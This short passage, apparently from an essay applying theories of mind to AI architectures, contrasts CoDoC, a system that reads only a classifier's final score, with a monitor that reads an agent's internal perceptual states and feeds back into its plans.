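A developer who wants to act on these theories should therefore check whether the predictor reads the base model's internal states and whether its output returns to the process that forms beliefs and chooses actions. CoDoC does neither, because it reads only the classifier's final score and returns nothing to the classifier. A monitor that reads an agent's perceptual layers and changes the agent's plans does both, whether it runs inside the agent's main network or on another computer.
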